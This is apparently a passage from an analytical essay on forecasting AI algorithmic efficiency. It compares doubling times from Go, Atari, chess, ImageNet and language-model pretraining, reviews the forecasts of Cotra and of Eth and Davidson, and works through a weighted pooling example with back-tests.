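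Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's accuracy rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it was a small part of the total cost.

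Ord's argument that reinforcement learning provides little information per unit of compute also does not, by itself, explain its flatter slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its performance curve would lie further to the right but be just as steep. Low information can explain a flatter slope only if the information per unit of compute falls during training. This may happen to some extent, since models tend to write longer attempts as they train.

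### Why low efficiency doesn't imply slow progress

Ord's figures describe how efficient reinforcement learning is at one time, whereas a doubling time describes how fast that efficiency changes. Suppose reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, and its efficiency doubles every 6 months and pretraining's every 12. After four years, reinforcement learning is 256 times more efficient than it was and pretraining 16 times, but reinforcement learning still needs 625 times as much compute. The starting gap would be the same if the doubling times were swapped, so it doesn't show which method is improving faster.

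No update rule can get more than one bit of information from a right-or-wrong reward. Further gains have to come from shorter attempts, more informative rewards, better-chosen problems or fuller use of each bit. Reinforcement learning may have more room for improvement because it is inefficient, and early gains on a new problem are often fast, but its current inefficiency doesn't show how quickly researchers will find these gains.

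Information per token can fall while algorithms improve. Ord cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the length of research-engineering tasks that models can complete was doubling every 7 months. If developers train on the longest tasks models can complete and attempts lengthen in proportion, the information per token halves every 7 months. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers would have to keep the tasks and the starting model fixed and record how much compute each new method needs.

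## Using progress in games to forecast AI efficiency in general

A forecast extends a doubling time into the future, where small differences compound quickly. The table does this for four doubling times.

| Doubling time | Record with about this rate | Gain in five years | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Go | 33,000× | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | Language-model pretraining | 180× | 6.6 years |
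| 11 months | Atari at DQN's level | 44× | 9.1 years |
| 16 months | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 13× | 13.3 years |

The last column matters for proposals to ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, such as the one in *The Closing Window*. Better algorithms let developers train an equally dangerous model with less compute, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. If they set it at a thousandth of the compute a dangerous model needs today, that margin would last just over three years at the Go rate of algorithmic progress and more than thirteen at the ImageNet rate.

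### What forecasters have taken from games

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model forecasts when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the world. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra first estimated the compute required from six hypotheses about how much computation "trained" the human brain. She then used trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending to estimate when developers could afford it.

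Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's section on algorithms in full. The section relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet. It also cited programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, whose running time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. It used evidence from games only indirectly, through a 2013 survey of six fields that included chess and Go. Paul Christiano, who knew the survey, thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra used no language data and none of Hernandez and Brown's figures for Go or Dota 2.

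Cotra then assumed slower progress than these sources showed, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the hypothesis. One reason was that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Cotra's adjustment to the ImageNet rate seems to have gone in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but later figures from Epoch AI put the rate at 3-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold. The unadjusted ImageNet rate would have given 13-fold. Dorner's Atari rate, published a year later, would have given 44-fold, which is closer to Epoch's figure. The Go rate would have given 33,000-fold, which is much too high.

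Astral Codex Ten attributes the low measured rate to the use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, since easy targets make progress look slow. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate for a harder ImageNet target. The 3-fold figure is also an unreliable standard of comparison. It matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, but that estimate has a very wide interval and covers 2012 to 2023, so it may be a poor guide to the years after Cotra's forecast.

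Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether automating AI research could accelerate progress without extra hardware. They list efficiency doubling times for image recognition, translation, Go, Dota 2, Atari, language models and algorithms in general. They give language models the most weight because automated researchers will probably be language models and because the language model study had the most data. Their estimated doubling time of about 6 months is the midpoint between 8 months for training and roughly 4 months for the falling cost of running a model. The game figures help to show that language models are in the middle of the range, but removing them would not change the estimate.

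Games have more influence on Eth and Davidson's second input, the returns to research effort. Here they cite Erdil and colleagues' estimates for chess and Atari, along with those for vision and two kinds of problem-solving software. But they consider vision more relevant, noting that the Atari estimate measures data efficiency and that the chess engines studied mostly didn't rely on deep learning. The follow-up forecast *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* draws heavily on estimates from Erdil's group.

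More recent forecasts use games even less. *From AGI to ASI*, from Google DeepMind, takes its estimate of training-efficiency gains, 3 to 6 times a year, from vision and language. It calculates that if better algorithms and hardware together cut the compute cost of running a model fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

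### The case for learning from games

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano accepts that chess is not the field most relevant to future AI. Its advantage is an unusually long history with a consistent measure of performance. Image classification has moved on to harder tasks, so its early and late results are difficult to combine into one record. The task in chess has stayed the same for decades, and rating lists such as the Swedish one AI Impacts describes pool thousands of games.

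Christiano's main argument is about returns to research rather than the speed of progress in chess. If doubling research effort doubles performance in several different fields, that is evidence that neural networks will respond similarly. If such returns are rare, there is more reason to doubt that they will continue for neural networks, even if they have held for a while.

This is a reasonable way to use games, but it doesn't justify copying a doubling time from one field to another. Two fields with the same returns will progress at different speeds if effort grows faster in one. The returns may also differ, since Erdil and colleagues' central estimates range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

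### Objections to chess as a guide

Several commenters on Christiano's proposal thought that the qualities that make chess easy to study also make it unrepresentative. A long history of measurable progress implies that progress was slow and that no single breakthrough solved the problem. One commenter argued that in other fields, a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, or researchers found a good method early and almost all later gains came from hardware.

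Christiano agreed that board games attracted early work because they offered an obvious way to start, but he knew of very few huge breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. Breakthroughs usually came before people cared about the problem. Chess progress has also been less steady than the objection implies, because one new program, Rybka 3, accounts for most of the rise in some rating lists between 2006 and 2013. Selection is still a serious problem when chess is the only evidence, and the remedy is to add fields that were not chosen for their smooth records.

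The same commenter described chess progress as an accumulation of narrow tricks, such as better tables of openings and endings, with no fundamental insights. Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". His reply supports using chess to forecast returns to effort, since both fields might reward persistent tinkering at a similar rate. It gives less support for forecasting efficiency gains, because a table of chess endings can't help a language model. Wu measured KataGo's techniques separately, so a forecaster using Go can at least remove part of the game-specific gain.

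Another commenter objected that today's strongest game programs rely on trained neural networks, which became practical only with new hardware, so records of older engines would describe a different kind of software. Christiano had seen no evidence that research on neural networks progresses differently, and expected better network designs and better search methods to be different but related kinds of improvement. Neither side offered data. The objection applies most to the chess-engine rate of about 19 months, which comes mostly from hand-built software, and applies little to Atari, where the agents are neural networks.

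A more general criticism is that nobody has shown where AI belongs between fields driven by software and fields driven by hardware. Choosing chess because it is easy to measure doesn't answer that. Christiano responded that someone who studies many fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who rejects every comparison. This favours drawing on a wide range of fields and giving a wide interval for the forecast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the criticism further, arguing that the existing data are weak, the models are misspecified, and targeted experiments would help more.

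### Grace's survey of six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) made the kind of broad comparison that Christiano wanted. The table lists chess and Go separately, although Grace counts them as one field.

| Field | Progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Solving logical formulas | 5–15% a year in competitions | All, since the hardware was fixed |
| Chess | About 50 Elo a year for four decades | About half |
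| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Large gains on selected problems | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | All, since the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Unclear |

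Overall, Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, but the individual rates differ greatly. Software for mixed integer programming doubled in speed every 12 months, while the competition programs for logical formulas needed roughly 10% less time each year, so their speed took more than six years to double.

Grace warns that readers should often treat such estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". One reason is that fast-moving problems attract extra attention. Another is that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those that matter more, such as the range of situations in which speech recognition works.

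The logical formulas show how large this effect can be. One researcher compiled examples to illustrate fast progress. In one, the time to solve a formula fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a doubling time of under two months, although the hardware may have changed too. Competitions measure progress on a large set of problems, including those on which programs barely improved.

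Grace thinks optimistic samples are still useful because they show how fast progress can be at the high end, and because a pattern that holds across many fields will probably hold in others. The survey also found that solving times tended to improve more for problems that initially took longer. For example, types of randomly generated formulas that had taken over 100 seconds needed on average 12% as much time two years later, by one of Grace's two measures, while those that had taken under a second took longer than before. A forecast based on easy targets could therefore be too low for a difficult new capability, as Astral Codex Ten believes happened to Cotra.

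### A procedure for pooling the records

These objections suggest a procedure that uses games without relying on them too heavily:

1. State the target, including the resource, the level of performance and the period.
2. Keep only records that measure the same resource. Leave out playing compute, frames and dollars unless there is a sound conversion.
3. Match maturity, because gains are usually fastest just after a field's first success.
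4. Compare the growth of research effort and experimental compute during the record with what is likely during the forecast. Lengthen the doubling time if growth will slow.
5. Remove gains that depend on one task's rules, or give the record less weight if nobody has measured them.
6. Exclude comparisons of only two systems, or limit them to a small share of the total.
7. Combine the remaining fields, with one value for each field so that a heavily studied one doesn't count several times.
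8. Widen the interval to allow for differences between fields as well as errors within each record.

The adjustment for effort can be large. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the compute available for experiments drives algorithmic progress. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast, so an 8-month doubling time becomes 16 months. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI systems will complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued.

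Their assumption is debatable because it leaves out researchers' labour, which Eth and Davidson treat as the main input. If automated researchers can make up for scarce compute, progress might not slow at all. A forecaster who is unsure can calculate results with and without the slowdown.

The last step addresses a flaw that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research found in Cotra's model, according to Astral Codex Ten. The model used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of distributions, which made its forecast overconfident.

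### A worked example

Suppose the target is a language model as capable as today's, and the question is how much less training compute it will need in five years. Three fields have long records in roughly the right unit:

- Language-model pretraining has a doubling time of 8.4 months. It gets half the weight because it matches the target best.
- Image recognition has estimates of 9 and 16 months, which combine to 12. It gets 30%.
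- Atari at DQN's level has a doubling time of 11 months. It gets 20%, because its compute figure is only approximate.

A weighted average on a logarithmic scale treats twice as fast and half as fast as equally large differences:

**doubling time = 8.4^0.5 × 12^0.3 × 11^0.2 ≈ 9.9 months**

About 6.1 such doublings fit in five years, which gives a 68-fold saving. The next table shows how the result depends on the weights and on the rate chosen for language models.

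| Choice | Doubling time | Saving in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 9.9 months | 68× |
| Equal weights | 10.4 months | 56× |
| Atari removed, others in proportion | 9.6 months | 76× |
| Language models only | 8.4 months | 141× |
| 10% of the weight moved to Go | 9.0 months | 101× |
| 50% of the weight moved to Go | 6.3 months | 750× |
| Language rate changed to Ho's 2026 guess of 3.6 months | 6.5 months | 625× |

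Removing Atari hardly changes the answer, because its rate is close to the others. The choice of language-model rate matters much more. Giving Go even a 10% weight raises the saving by half, which is a lot of influence for a comparison of two systems from one company.

Uncertainty in the doubling time matters even more. The original estimate for language models could be off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The same error in the pooled doubling time would give a range of 5.5 to 18 months, or an efficiency gain of 10 to 2,000 times. Differences between fields could plausibly add an independent error of the same size, since the chess-engine rate is about twice the pooled figure. Combining the two errors widens the range to 4.3 to 23 months, and the efficiency gain to 6 to 16,000 times.

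The second factor of 1.8 is a judgement, and the slow progress on logical formulas would justify a larger one. Records from games and other software add little to the central estimate. They are most useful for choosing this factor, because they show how much the speed of progress can vary between fields.

Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute for experiments grew half as fast as it did over the period these records cover, the pooled doubling time would roughly double and the central saving would fall from 68-fold to about 8-fold.

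### Checking the rates against later results

A good back-test projects an old rate of progress forward from the date of the estimate and compares the result with a later measurement of the same resource at the same target. Only one test in the game records comes close to meeting this standard.

| Rate and starting point | Later result | Forecast gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 4 months, from the end of 2017 | KataGo against ELF OpenGo, 2019 | 8× to 64× | About 50× |
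| Atari, 11 months, from the end of 2018 | Same 57 games and target, August 2020 | 3.5× | None |
| Atari, 11 months, from Rainbow in 2017 | BBF on 26 games, 2023 | About 64× | At least 16× |

KataGo is not a valid test of the Go forecast, though the forecast appears to do well on it. KataGo's compute saving is measured against ELF OpenGo rather than AlphaZero's own training run, and part of the saving is specific to Go. There appears to be no later measurement of the total compute needed to reach AlphaGo Zero's strength. Extending the 4-month rate to the end of 2026 implies a further reduction in compute of more than 100 million times, which nobody has tested.

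The second row has the right target and resource, and the forecast fails, although researchers had largely moved on to other tests by then. This check is also not completely independent, because the 11-month rate comes from Dorner's data, which cover part of the same period.

BBF can't be used to check the 11-month rate, because its games and run lengths differ from those used to estimate it. No valid check of that rate exists for the period after August 2020.

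Chess has a similar gap. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the top rating on the Swedish list as 3,529 at some point in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020. This 29-point rise fits the earlier trend of 50 points a year only if the first rating dates from late 2019. The period is also too short to test a trend lasting decades, and the ratings don't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better hardware.

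Language models allow a rough test of whether rates of progress in games predict progress elsewhere. Gundlach estimated that the compute needed to match a small GPT-2 model fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026. Over those seven years, the 16-month doubling time from ImageNet implies a 38-fold saving, the 11-month doubling time from Atari about 200-fold, and the 4-month doubling time from Go 2 million-fold. By this measure, the ImageNet rate came closest, and the Go rate overestimated the saving by a factor of 70,000.

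A different measure gives nearly the opposite ranking. Using combined benchmarks, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a doubling time of 4.6 months for recent language models, which is close to the Go rate and far from the ImageNet rate. Their estimate includes gains from post-training, better data and larger scale, while Gundlach's keeps the data and the size of the task fixed. A forecaster has to decide which of these quantities to predict before choosing a game or another field as a guide.

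Two experiments would provide the missing checks within games. Researchers could train a current Go program until it matches AlphaGo Zero, counting the compute for both self-play and network updates. They could also run recent Atari agents on all 57 games until they reach DQN's median score, recording both the computing operations and the frames.
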